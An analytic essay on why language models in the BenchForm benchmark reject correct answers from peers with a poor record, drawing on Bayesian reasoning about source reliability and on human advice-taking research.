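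Across all tasks, Llama3.1-70B lost about 36% of its right answers under Correct Guidance, where correct peers had no history, and 73.5% under Doubt, so about half of its CR-D may be unrelated to learned distrust. That proportion is much lower for GPT-4o, Qwen2-72B and Gemma2-27B, which lost only 2% or 3% of their right answers under Correct Guidance. Their large losses under Doubt must come from something in the history, alone or combined with the peers' current answer.

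### Imitating the mistakes in the prompt

A full Doubt prompt contains 30 wrong answers from peers, which could lead a model to make similar mistakes as well as to distrust the peers, because language models tend to imitate what is in their prompts. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of texts labeled by category, followed by a new text to classify. In one condition, every label was wrong because each category was consistently replaced with another. After 40 such examples, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. When half the labels were correct, the gap was 12 points.

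On tasks with more than two categories, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the particular wrong category that the exchange required, so its errors were not just confusion. Halawi and colleagues also examined the models' intermediate predictions. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong, and the wrong examples reduced it only in later layers. Disabling five attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, reduced the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets. All the models in this work were small and are now old, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the models in BenchForm.

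This kind of imitation could explain Llama3.1-405B's failure on Hyperbaton. The model can identify the correct adjective order, but with so many wrong choices in its context, it might produce another. Web of Lies is much harder to explain this way, because a model has to identify the wrong answer to continue a series of wrong answers, and GPT-4o was barely above chance when it answered alone. The effect of a single round also fits poorly with imitation. Halawi and colleagues found that the gap generally widened as examples accumulated, whereas Llama3-70B reached about nine tenths of its full CR-D after one earlier round. The comparison isn't exact, though, because that round contained six wrong answers.

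A model could instead continue the pattern of disagreement on the "You" lines, which requires seeing the peers' current answer but no knowledge of the subject. This strategy would score zero under both Doubt and Trust. GPT-4o's scores on Web of Lies were close to that, at 2.3% under Doubt and 6.4% under Trust.

Relying completely on the peers' record would have the same effect, since an agent would accept an answer from peers who have always been right and reject one from peers who have always been wrong. BenchForm can't separate these two explanations because whenever it varies the peers' record, it also varies the "You" lines.

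### Answers that change without any peers

Some of the answers lost under Doubt would probably have changed anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, without seeing one another's answers. The researchers then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and asked every copy each one again in three separate ways: with no information about peers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

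Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of the 5,200 agent-question pairs when they had no information about peers, and in 46.9% when they saw the peers' answers. In more than half of the pairs where the answer changed after the model saw peers' answers, it also changed without them, although not always to the same answer. The rate without peers ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

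These rates are high partly because they cover only the questions on which identical copies had already disagreed, about a fifth of the total. The wording of the second request also mattered. On all 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. BenchForm instead puts the question in a fresh prompt without the model's earlier answer, so the closest comparison is a check in which Hao and colleagues asked the model each GPQA-Diamond question three times in identical form. The answers differed in 22.4% of the possible pairs.

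Instability can therefore raise CR-D considerably. In the condition without peers, GPT-4o gave up 452 correct answers, about 24% of those it started with, which is close to its CR-D of 26.6% on BenchForm. In principle, a model that guessed afresh each time could have a CR-D of 50% on yes-or-no questions without using its peers' answers.

But instability can't easily explain the fall in accuracy. If answers vary only by chance between two identical requests, about as many should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In the study by Hao and colleagues, accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after reconsideration. On BenchForm, however, GPT-4o answered 19% of all questions correctly alone but incorrectly under Doubt, and about 6% incorrectly alone but correctly under Doubt. For Llama3-70B, the figures were 46% and 1%.

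Hao and colleagues remove unstable answers before they measure the influence of peers. Of the 3,277 pairs that stayed the same without peers, 960 changed to a peer's answer once the model saw it. Of these, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A similar filter would improve the Doubt test. The experimenter would ask each question at least twice without peers and calculate CR-D only from the questions that the model answered correctly every time.

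### Controls that could separate the explanations

Three further conditions would help to show what in a Doubt prompt causes the losses. All would keep the five earlier rounds as they are and change only what the model sees with the current question. Six new peers could give the correct answer, the peers could give no current answer at all, or the original peers could be wrong yet again. On yes-or-no questions, the explanations predict the following scores, relative to the model's score alone:

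| Explanation | New peers, all correct | No current peer answers | Same peers, wrong again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of these particular peers | Same or higher | Same | Higher |
| A habit of contradicting others, copied from "You" | Lower | Same | Higher |
| Imitation of wrong answers | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Opposition that needs no history | Lower | Same | Higher |
| Answers that vary by chance | Same | Same | Same |

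The condition without current peer answers would also be a better baseline for a model that ignores its peers. If the earlier rounds work as examples and raise accuracy on a task such as Sports Understanding, the improvement would appear in that condition, separate from any effect of current peer answers.

The condition with new peers might not be decisive, because a model could distrust other players in general, including new ones. Low scores would then fit either broad distrust or a habit of contradiction. An experimenter could separate the two by deleting the "You" lines, so that the history showed the peers' mistakes but nobody contradicting them. On Hyperbaton, a capable model could still see that the peers had been wrong. On Web of Lies, which the models can barely solve without written reasoning, the experimenter would have to print the correct answer after each round.

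## When rejecting a distrusted source is reasonable

Even if experiments with such controls confirmed that a model rejects correct answers because the peers who give them have been wrong before, the model might not be making a mistake. The accountant whose six colleagues have been wrong five times in a row has some reason to expect a sixth error. The accountant can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how strong that reason is, but must first make several assumptions about the colleagues.

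### How much a distrusted answer should count

Let a question have *k* options, and let a peer's reliability *r* be the probability that it picks the right one. If its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, it picks any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/(k − 1). The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. When the peer reports an answer, Bayes' rule changes the odds of that answer as follows:

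new odds = old odds × r(k − 1) / (1 − r)

The factor equals 1 when r = 1/k, the success rate of a blind guess, so the report changes nothing. The report is evidence for the answer if r is higher than 1/k and evidence against it if r is lower. On a yes-or-no question, a peer that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, as long as the listener reverses the less accurate peer's answers.

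The accountant has to estimate *r* from the record. A common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* correct answers out of *n*, the average estimate is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), so a source that was wrong five times out of five has an estimated *r* of 1/7. For a single new report, only this average matters, however uncertain the accountant is about *r*.

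The colleagues have always answered alike, so for now they count as one source. Whether the expense is deductible is a yes-or-no question, so the factor is 1/6. If the accountant was 80% sure that it is deductible, the odds were 4 to 1. When the colleagues also say yes, the odds fall to 4 to 6, a probability of 40%, and the accountant should answer no. That answer is wrong, but it is the best one given what the accountant knew. Only someone who was more than 6/7 (about 86%) sure beforehand should still say yes.

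More options make a reversal harder to justify, because a source that is usually wrong then says less about which answer is right. With r = 1/7, the factor is (k − 1)/6:

| Options | Factor | Confidence in the reported answer, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 40% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 57% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 67% |
| 7 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 86% |

With four options, the accountant should become less confident but keep the same answer. With ten, a source that is right one time in seven does better than guessing, so its agreement should make the accountant slightly more confident. Six of the 13 tasks in BenchForm have only two options, and doing the opposite of the peers is easiest to defend on those tasks.

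The report should also raise the accountant's estimate of the colleagues' reliability, from 14% to 17.5%, because they gave an answer that the accountant already thought likely. Collins, Hahn et al. (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, study this connection between what a source says and how reliable it seems.

### Whether a source can be worse than guessing

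Under a uniform prior, the colleagues are as likely to be right 10% of the time as 90%. Most people would probably start with more trust than that. If the accountant had started as though the colleagues had already answered one question correctly, the five errors would give r = 1/4 and a factor of 1/3, and confidence in yes would fall only to 57%.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a scientific instrument as a source that is either completely reliable, with probability ρ, or answers at random. If the random answers are coin tosses, a report on a yes-or-no question multiplies the odds of the reported answer by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is never less than 1. A single confirmed error shows that the source is not completely reliable, so ρ becomes zero. The accountant should then ignore the colleagues and remain 80% sure. On these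 assumptions, it can be right to give a source no weight, but never to do the opposite of what it recommends.

The choice between the two models depends on why the source makes mistakes. Someone guessing by coin toss would get five answers in a row wrong once in 32 attempts. Suppose the accountant initially put the odds at 32 to 1 that the colleagues were guessing rather than working from a misunderstanding that always led them to the wrong answer. After five errors, the two explanations would be equally likely. The chance that the colleagues' next answer is right would again be r = 1/4, which leaves the accountant 57% sure of yes.

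Language models make systematic mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Such mistakes are concentrated on one option, whereas the formula treats them as spread evenly across the wrong options. If 87% of a source's mistakes on a four-option question would land on the option it is now reporting, then with r = 1/7 the factor for that option drops from 1/2 to about 1/5. Conversely, an answer that the source seldom gives by mistake can become more likely when the source gives it, even if the source is usually wrong.

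### Six peers or one

If the six colleagues had worked separately, each one's answer would multiply the odds that the expense is deductible by 1/6, and all six together would multiply them by about 1/47,000. An accountant who had been 99.9% sure that the expense was deductible should then be about 98% sure that it is not.

That conclusion requires near certainty that they are independent. If there is an even chance that five of them are copying the sixth, all six will say yes about 7% of the time when yes is right and 63% of the time when it is wrong, a factor of about 1/9. Even a 10% chance of copying brings the factor back to about 1/31. This is because six independent sources as bad as these would almost never all say yes when yes is right, so copying would be the only likely explanation for their agreement.

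The record contains evidence of whether the sources copy one another. On a four-option question, six independent sources that are each right with probability r = 1/7, and whose mistakes are evenly spread, would all give the same answer about once in 600 questions. BenchForm's peers always agree because Weng and colleagues followed Asch in making them unanimous. On yes-or-no questions, agreement is weaker evidence of copying, since six such sources would all be wrong, and therefore agree, about 40% of the time.

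Agreement among distrusted sources can also be more credible when the sources are independent. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines cases in which a strange report from several independent witnesses deserves more confidence than an ordinary one, because witnesses who were guessing would be unlikely to give the same strange answer. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their opinion of sources that are independent or share a background, and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

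When six language models agree, their agreement is stronger evidence than one model's answer but weaker than the agreement of six independent sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. In the test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

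Discussion makes the answers even more dependent on one another. Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, warn that when people base testimony on what others believe, evidence can seem stronger as it passes from person to person. In a debate between models, this could happen from the second round on.

### Old errors and other topics

The accountant has also assumed that the five failures say something about the sixth question. If they concerned payroll, or if the colleagues have since looked up the rules, the record may be irrelevant. Let *w* be the probability that it still applies, and let r be 1/2 if it doesn't. The estimate becomes:

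r = w × 1/7 + (1 − w) × 1/2

With w = 1/2, r is about 0.32, and the accountant should still be 65% sure that the expense is deductible. Reversing from 80% confidence is justified only if w is more than 0.84. In BenchForm, the earlier questions come from the same task as the current one, so the record is at least relevant. A system that keeps records on its peers for months would need some rule for discarding old errors.

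### Judging peers by one's own answers

The calculations so far assume that the accountant knows the colleagues were wrong. In BenchForm, the model has to judge this by comparing the peers' answers with its own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the probability that a judge and an adviser agree on a yes-or-no question. If the judge is right with probability *a* and the two make their mistakes independently:

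probability of agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

An accountant who is right 70% of the time would disagree with a source of reliability 0.2 on 62% of questions, and with one of reliability 0.8 on 38%. Five disagreements in a row would therefore favour a reliability of 0.2 over 0.8 by about 12 to 1, while five confirmed errors would favour it by 1,024 to 1. On Web of Lies, where GPT-4o working alone was right 55% of the time, five disagreements would favour the lower reliability by only about 1.8 to 1.

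This difference is large enough to change the accountant's answer. With the uniform prior, five disagreements give an estimate of about 0.24 for r, while five confirmed errors give 0.14. At 0.24, confidence in yes falls from 80% to 56%, so the accountant should still say yes. An accountant who treats every disagreement as a proven error would drop to 40% and reject a correct answer that the evidence still favours.

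Pescetelli and Yeung also tested how well people judge advisers without feedback. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which had more, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and could then revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers were right 60% or 80% of the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. The more accurate advisers had more influence both with and without feedback. Without feedback, the difference in accuracy is hard to notice, because someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with the less accurate advisers on 54% of questions and with the more accurate ones on 62%.

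In the second experiment, some advisers tended to make the same mistakes as the participant. One was 60% accurate but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, while another was 80% accurate and agreed 60% of the time. Without feedback, people's trust ratings rose with how often an adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy, although accurate advisers influenced their answers somewhat more. The agreeable but inaccurate adviser was designed to agree slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when the participant was right, so its agreement should have made people less confident.

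An agent that grades its peers by how often they agree with it can lose trust in the peer that could correct it. One defence is to count a disagreement more heavily when the agent is sure of its own answer. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a judge that did this, and it could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones even when both agreed with it equally often, whereas a judge that only counted agreements mostly could not. *Low prior probability and witness reliability* argues that an improbable report should not always count against its source, since otherwise a witness would lose credibility just by reading out the winning number of a fair lottery.

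Shared mistakes are probably a particular problem among language models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that among sources with the same error rate, the worst is the one whose errors fall on the wrong answer the receiving model is already most likely to choose. Such a source would also tend to agree with the receiving model, which would therefore trust it more than a source with different errors.

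Still, without feedback, an agent's own opinions may be its only evidence about its peers, and they are useful if they are good enough. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* simulates agents that judge a source by these opinions, and compares this strategy with assuming a fixed reliability for the source. The strategy does better when the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically under unfavourable conditions. For example, if a source consistently lies, an agent that begins with no opinion and a little trust will believe the lie and then count each repetition as another correct report.

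### Communities that stop learning

If every member of a group distrusts those who disagree, the group as a whole may stop learning. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulate scientists who choose between action A, which they know succeeds half the time, and action B, which is in fact better. Each scientist has a credence, the probability they assign to B being better, and tests B only if it is above one half. Everyone sees everyone's results, and nobody falsifies anything. But the scientists doubt data from anyone whose credence differs from theirs:

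t = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

new credence = t × (credence if the data are real) + (1 − t) × (credence if they are not)

Here *t* is the scientist's confidence that the reported data are real, *d* is the gap between the two credences, *m* sets how quickly trust falls as the gap grows, and *p* is the probability the scientist gave such data in advance. Once d × m reaches 1, t equals p, and the report has no effect.

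In one example, two scientists start with credences in B of 0.6 and 0.3. The first tests B and sees seven successes in ten attempts. The first scientist's credence rises to 0.88, but the second's rises only to 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the second will trust the first's next result even less, although that result will also be honest.

Without distrust, every simulation ended in agreement, usually on the truth. With distrust, 40% of simulations across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried ended in agreement on B, 10% in agreement on A and 50% in permanent division. Scientists who still prefer A never test B themselves, and they ignore those who do. In another version, a scientist treats data from someone with a very different credence as evidence against what the data show. The accountant's calculation justified this kind of reversal, but here it usually left more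 scientists with the false belief.

O'Connor and Weatherall consider the scientists' rule justifiable, though they don't claim it is rational. If a paediatrician says that cow's milk contains no nutrition, a parent has good reason to doubt the paediatrician's other claims. They also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one participant always produces biased results, much as the tobacco industry did from the 1950s. The other participants in that model reach better beliefs if they can learn to give the biased one less weight. Distrust does harm in O'Connor and Weatherall's own model partly because all its scientists are honest and equally competent, so none of them deserves to be distrusted.

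They suggest instead doubting sources whose results persistently differ from those of most others. An agent following this rule would not use its own opinion as the standard, but the rule relies on the majority being independent and mostly right. In a Doubt prompt, it would favour the six peers over "You", although the peers have been wrong.

Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that even unbiased Bayesian reasoners can move apart on the same evidence, merely because they began with different views of its source. For example, suppose two people each think the answer to a question is 50% likely to be yes, and then hear a source say yes. If one puts the source's reliability at 0.8 and the other at 1/7, they end at 80% and 14%. Both have updated correctly, so whether either is making a mistake depends on whether their estimates of the source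 were justified.

### When a rejection is a mistake

Rejecting a single correct answer doesn't prove that an agent made an error, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Error has to be judged from the agent's policy, meaning how it weighs its peers over many questions. The policy is wrong when the weight it gives them doesn't match the reliability that the available evidence supports.

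A good policy can even get the lowest possible score under the Doubt protocol. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its own answer on every yes-or-no question and is right 80% of the time. It meets many groups of peers who have failed five times in a row and who are right one time in seven. The agent is right 80% of the time if it ignores them, and 86% of the time if it always gives the opposite of their answer, as Bayes' rule recommends here. An agent that follows Bayes' rule in this way would score zero under Doubt, where the peers are now always right. A fairer test would let peers with the same record be right or wrong at a known rate, then measure accuracy over all the questions. Experimenters can also state the peers' reliability as a number and compare the agent's response with what Bayes' rule recommends.

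This makes GPT-4o's score of 2.3% on Web of Lies less damning than it looks. When a model's own opinion is little better than a guess, slight distrust of its peers is enough to determine its answer to nearly every question. Starting from a uniform prior, five unconfirmed disagreements on this task give an r of about 0.42, so the model should go against its peers unless it is more than 58% sure that they are right. If the prior had also included one earlier correct answer from the peers, r would be about 0.6 after the same disagreements, and the model should have accepted their answers. The evidence in the prompt is so weak that the best choice depends on the prior.

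Llama3.1-405B's result on Hyperbaton is harder to defend, because the model was right 90% of the time alone. Suppose its confidence matched its accuracy and it counted the peers as one source with five confirmed errors. It should then have kept every answer it was more than 6/7 sure of. With an average confidence of 90%, at most 70% of its answers could have been at or below that level, so it should have scored at least 30% under Doubt, but it scored 10.3%. A score that low could be justified if the model had good reason to think the six peers were working separately. With a 50% chance that the peers were copying, the minimum falls to about 2%.

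## How people treat sources that have been wrong

Llama3.1-405B rejected correct answers about adjective order more often than its peers' five errors seem to justify. It may have learned this tendency from people, who wrote most of the text that language models are trained on. That explanation works only if people also reject correct answers from sources with a bad record. Asch's experiments can't show whether they do, because he didn't vary the group's past accuracy. In a 1954 experiment by Bernard Mausner, subjects saw a partner succeed or fail at a relevant task before the two made judgments together. Successful partners influenced them more. Later researchers measured this kind of influence on a numerical scale.

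### How far a poor adviser moves people

Most of this research follows a simple procedure called the judge-advisor system. A person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and can then revise the first one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

One sample question in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) is when the Suez Canal opened. The person's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. Giving the advice a weight of 0 means staying at 1905, and giving it a weight of 1 means answering 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight would have been just under 0.5. In Yaniv's first study, 30 students answered 15 questions about historical dates, with advice drawn at random from other students' estimates. The students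 gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, which would put the Suez answer at about 1885.

Averaging one's own estimate with an adviser's doesn't always work well, but it is a sensible policy when the two people are about equally accurate. People usually give the adviser's estimate less weight than their own, even when they know nothing bad about the adviser. Psychologists therefore call this egocentric discounting.

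People give less weight to advice from a source with a poor record than from one with a good record. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight of advice in three studies and what people would pay for it in a fourth. According to Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people answering general-knowledge questions gave a poor adviser a weight of 0.26 and a good one 0.52. On the Suez question, a person would answer about 1885 with the poor adviser's weight and 1866 with the good adviser's. The poor advisers had about as much influence as the unknown students in Yaniv's later study, although the people and questions were different.

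*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Most of these experiments described the adviser, for example as a novice or an expert, without letting people see the adviser make mistakes, so the figures mainly show the effect of labels and other second-hand information. They are still fairly consistent with Yaniv and Kleinberger's result, where people could judge the adviser by their record.

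The models in BenchForm also discounted peers with a bad record. GPT-4o corrected far fewer of its wrong answers when correct peers had a bad history than when they had none. The similarity to people ends with questions that a model got right alone. Llama3-70B abandoned 70% of its right answers when peers with a bad history agreed with them. Someone who gives an adviser even a small positive weight has no reason to abandon an answer because the adviser agrees with it. The weight of advice can't measure this kind of change, because the formula divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate.

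### Advice that people know is useless

People can also make the opposite mistake and give bad advice too much weight. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) ran four experiments in which they presented some advice as useless. Participants still moved their estimates toward it, even after the researchers accounted for deliberate use of the advice. Schultze and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary number. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight, but the numbers still affected their judgments.

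Advice can keep influencing people even when they have their own results to learn from. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) gave participants a single recommendation before a learning task, and it affected their choices long afterwards. The best explanation was that participants valued an outcome more highly when it came from the recommended option. Someone who learns this way will be slow to notice a poor recommendation.

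These results suggest that human distrust is a weak model for what happened in BenchForm. A person who saw 1830 from a source they knew to be useless would probably still answer slightly below 1905. GPT-4o's own answers on Web of Lies were no better than guesses, yet it almost always chose the answer its peers had rejected. The contrast is partly due to the question formats, since a small pull toward the advice is visible on a numerical scale but would change few multiple-choice answers.

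### When people do the opposite

In Yaniv's first study, people's final estimates fell between their first estimate and the advice more than 95% of the time. They therefore seldom moved away from the advice, but the advisers had no bad record that might have made them do so. Many advice studies would also have trouble detecting such moves, because they treat the weight of advice as a number between 0 and 1, and moving away gives a negative value.

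People have little reason to reverse an adviser's answer when the question asks for a date or a distance. If the adviser is always wrong and says 1830, that rules out 1830 but leaves many other years to choose from. A yes-or-no question has only one other answer, so reversing a source that is nearly always wrong will usually give the right one. The students in Willis and Hollander's experiment faced this kind of question, and those with an unreliable partner moved toward contradicting the partner.

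Those students got feedback after each judgment, so they could see that the partner was usually wrong. The models in BenchForm got no feedback, yet some reversed their peers' answers almost completely on certain tasks. Research on people supports this reversal less than any other part of the models' behaviour. A person in the models' position might reverse just as strongly, but the advice studies give little reason to expect it.

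In 2008, Timothy Behrens and colleagues introduced another two-option task that can show how people follow changes in an adviser's reliability. People choose between a blue and a green rectangle, and can learn from past rewards and from another person's suggestions. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* describes a later version in which participants made 290 choices while the colour more likely to be rewarded changed from time to time. Each rectangle also showed how many points it could earn, so the less likely colour was sometimes the better choice.

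Behrens and colleagues found that people learned about their adviser in much the same way as about the colours, though separate parts of the brain handled the two. If a source's reliability keeps changing, someone learning this way should give recent answers more weight than old ones, so a source that improves can regain its influence.

### One mistake or several

Adults can usually combine an adviser's successes and failures into a rough overall impression, but young children may respond more simply. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) showed three- and four-year-olds short films in which two women named four familiar objects. In one film, one woman called a brush a brush and the other called it a plate. The women then gave different made-up names to unfamiliar objects, such as "toma" and "gobi" for a rubber squeegee, and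 the children had to say which name was right.

The first experiment had 20 children in each age group after the researchers removed one child's data. The last two columns show how often the children chose the name given by the more accurate woman. Guessing would give 50%.

| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
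| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

In the last two rows, the difference in accuracy is the same, 75 percentage points, but the three-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman only when she had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that children of this age mistrust anyone who has made a single error. When asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, the one with 75% accuracy or the one with 0%, some children said both.

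The four-year-olds chose the more accurate woman in all three conditions, but they might simply have trusted anyone who was always right and distrusted anyone who was always wrong. To test this, Pasquini and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing a woman who was right 75% of the time with one who was right 25% of the time. The four-year-olds still tended to accept the more accurate woman's names, but showed no clear preference for her when choosing whom to ask. The three-year-olds showed no clear preference in either case.

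A single wrong round also produced most of the effect in Llama3-70B and GPT-4o. Reacting this quickly is partly reasonable. With a uniform prior, one confirmed error lowers a source's estimated reliability from 1/2 to 1/3, almost half of the drop to 1/7 that five errors produce. In BenchForm, however, every peer errs in a wrong round, and no peer mixes right and wrong answers across the earlier rounds. The benchmark therefore can't show how a model treats a peer that is right 75% of the time, and its results don't establish that the models judge sources like three-year-olds.

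The children's test also differs from the Doubt protocol in asking the subject to choose between two people's answers. A child who prefers the accurate woman's "toma" may be following her, avoiding the other woman, or both. And because both names are made up, neither is correct, so the experiment can't show whether children refuse a correct answer from someone they distrust.

The study resembles BenchForm in one respect, because the children had to recognize the women's mistakes for themselves. They could do this reliably because they knew what a brush was. Adults who get no feedback have more trouble spotting mistakes when they are unsure of the answer themselves. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports that people who estimated historical dates without feedback preferred advisers who tended to agree with them, but showed no systematic preference for accurate ones. People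 given feedback strongly preferred accurate advisers.

### Why a lost reputation is slow to return

Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In Bailey and colleagues' account of the argument, people worry more about getting bad advice from an average adviser than about missing good advice, so they would treat average advisers much like bad ones. The meta-analysis partly fits this, because neutral descriptions raised the weight given to advice by only five points over unfavourable ones, while favourable descriptions raised it by another eleven.

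The order of an adviser's successes and failures also matters. *First Impressions Matter* reports that people in a financial advice experiment more often followed advisers who gave good advice first and bad advice later than advisers who did the reverse. Good advice may therefore improve an adviser's reputation less when it comes late than when it comes early.

Trust recovers slowly partly because distrust can prevent people from discovering their mistake. *Why So Cynical?* describes an experiment in which participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game involving money. They underestimated how many would prove trustworthy, even when accurate estimates earned a reward. People may learn this pessimism from ordinary experience, because they find out when they wrongly trust someone but usually not when they wrongly refuse to.

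A debate between language models can avoid this trap because the peer's answer stays in the transcript even when the subject agent rejects it, and a later check can show that the answer was right. The trap would return if the system stopped asking a distrusted peer for answers. BenchForm can't measure whether trust recovers, because its peers' records never improve before the final question, but its results match the human studies in that bad records have more influence than good ones.

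### Mistakes by algorithms and warning systems

People may react differently when the source is a machine. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

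Professionals don't always resist algorithms either. Pálfi and colleagues asked British general practitioners to estimate the cancer risk of hypothetical patients, then showed them the estimate of an established risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator's estimate as much weight as their own, and its influence didn't fall substantially when the two conflicted. This is some evidence against a general aversion to algorithms. But because the patients were hypothetical, there were no later diagnoses to show the doctors that the calculator had been wrong, so the study doesn't test whether they would trust it less after seeing it make a mistake.

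Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a 2015 experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads and faced a large penalty if they didn't salt before a freeze. They followed the advice less and made worse decisions when it produced many false alarms, but slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

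This experiment also shows why a source that is usually wrong may still deserve attention. If salting costs one sixth as much as the penalty for an icy road, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice exceeds one in six, so a warning that is false four times out of five is still worth following. This problem doesn't arise in BenchForm, which scores every wrong answer alike. An agent that checks code or medical advice often faces it, because rejecting a correct warning can do much more harm than checking a false one.

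### Vigilance that leaves room for correction

*Decision-making for a social world* explains egocentric discounting in evolutionary terms. People's own judgment normally serves their interests, whereas others may gain by misleading them. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but that too much trust outside it can have very bad consequences. Discounting advice could therefore be sensible over a lifetime, even if it looks inefficient in an experiment with honest advisers.

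Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have to be selective about what they doubt. People depend on others for most of what they know, so they need protection against error and deceit. But someone who believed nobody would lose the benefits of communication, including the chance to have a false belief corrected. Listeners can judge the source's competence and honesty, or they can judge the message itself, for example by considering whether it fits what they already know and whether the reasons for it are good.

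A distrusted source can still persuade people who judge the message itself. The accountant's six colleagues could point to the paragraph of the tax code that makes the expense deductible. Once the accountant could read it, the colleagues' five earlier mistakes would matter much less. *Decision-making for a social world* likewise describes argument as how people avoid the losses that come from heavy discounting. BenchForm's peers can't persuade this way because they give no reasons.

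The lack of reasons can't by itself explain doubt, though. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* discusses the common theory that people favour their own opinions because they know their own reasons better than an adviser's. If that were a rational cause of discounting, people should discount advice less when they no longer have their original evidence in front of them, but Soll and Mannes found that they didn't. In BenchForm, peers give no reasons under either Correct Guidance or Doubt, so the lack of reasons can't explain the difference between the two conditions.

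### Social motives and similar outcomes

People may also accept advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, reviews several of them. Ignoring someone's advice may offend them and make them unwilling to help again. Taking at least some of it can also follow a social norm or return a favour. In many of the experiments, the adviser is only a series of numbers that can't take offence, but participants may still be as polite as they would be to a person. *Trust is a two way street* reports that people also take more advice from advisers who have first shown trust in them.

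Motives like these could explain why people seldom ignore poor advice completely. A language model has no obvious reason to keep Mary or John willing to help next time, although it may imitate the politeness in its training text. Without such motives, a model might reject a distrusted peer more completely than a person would. Social motives can also lead people to reject advice, since Nail and colleagues list dislike of a source as one reason for anticonformity. BenchForm does not directly support either possibility because its scores measure answers, not motives.

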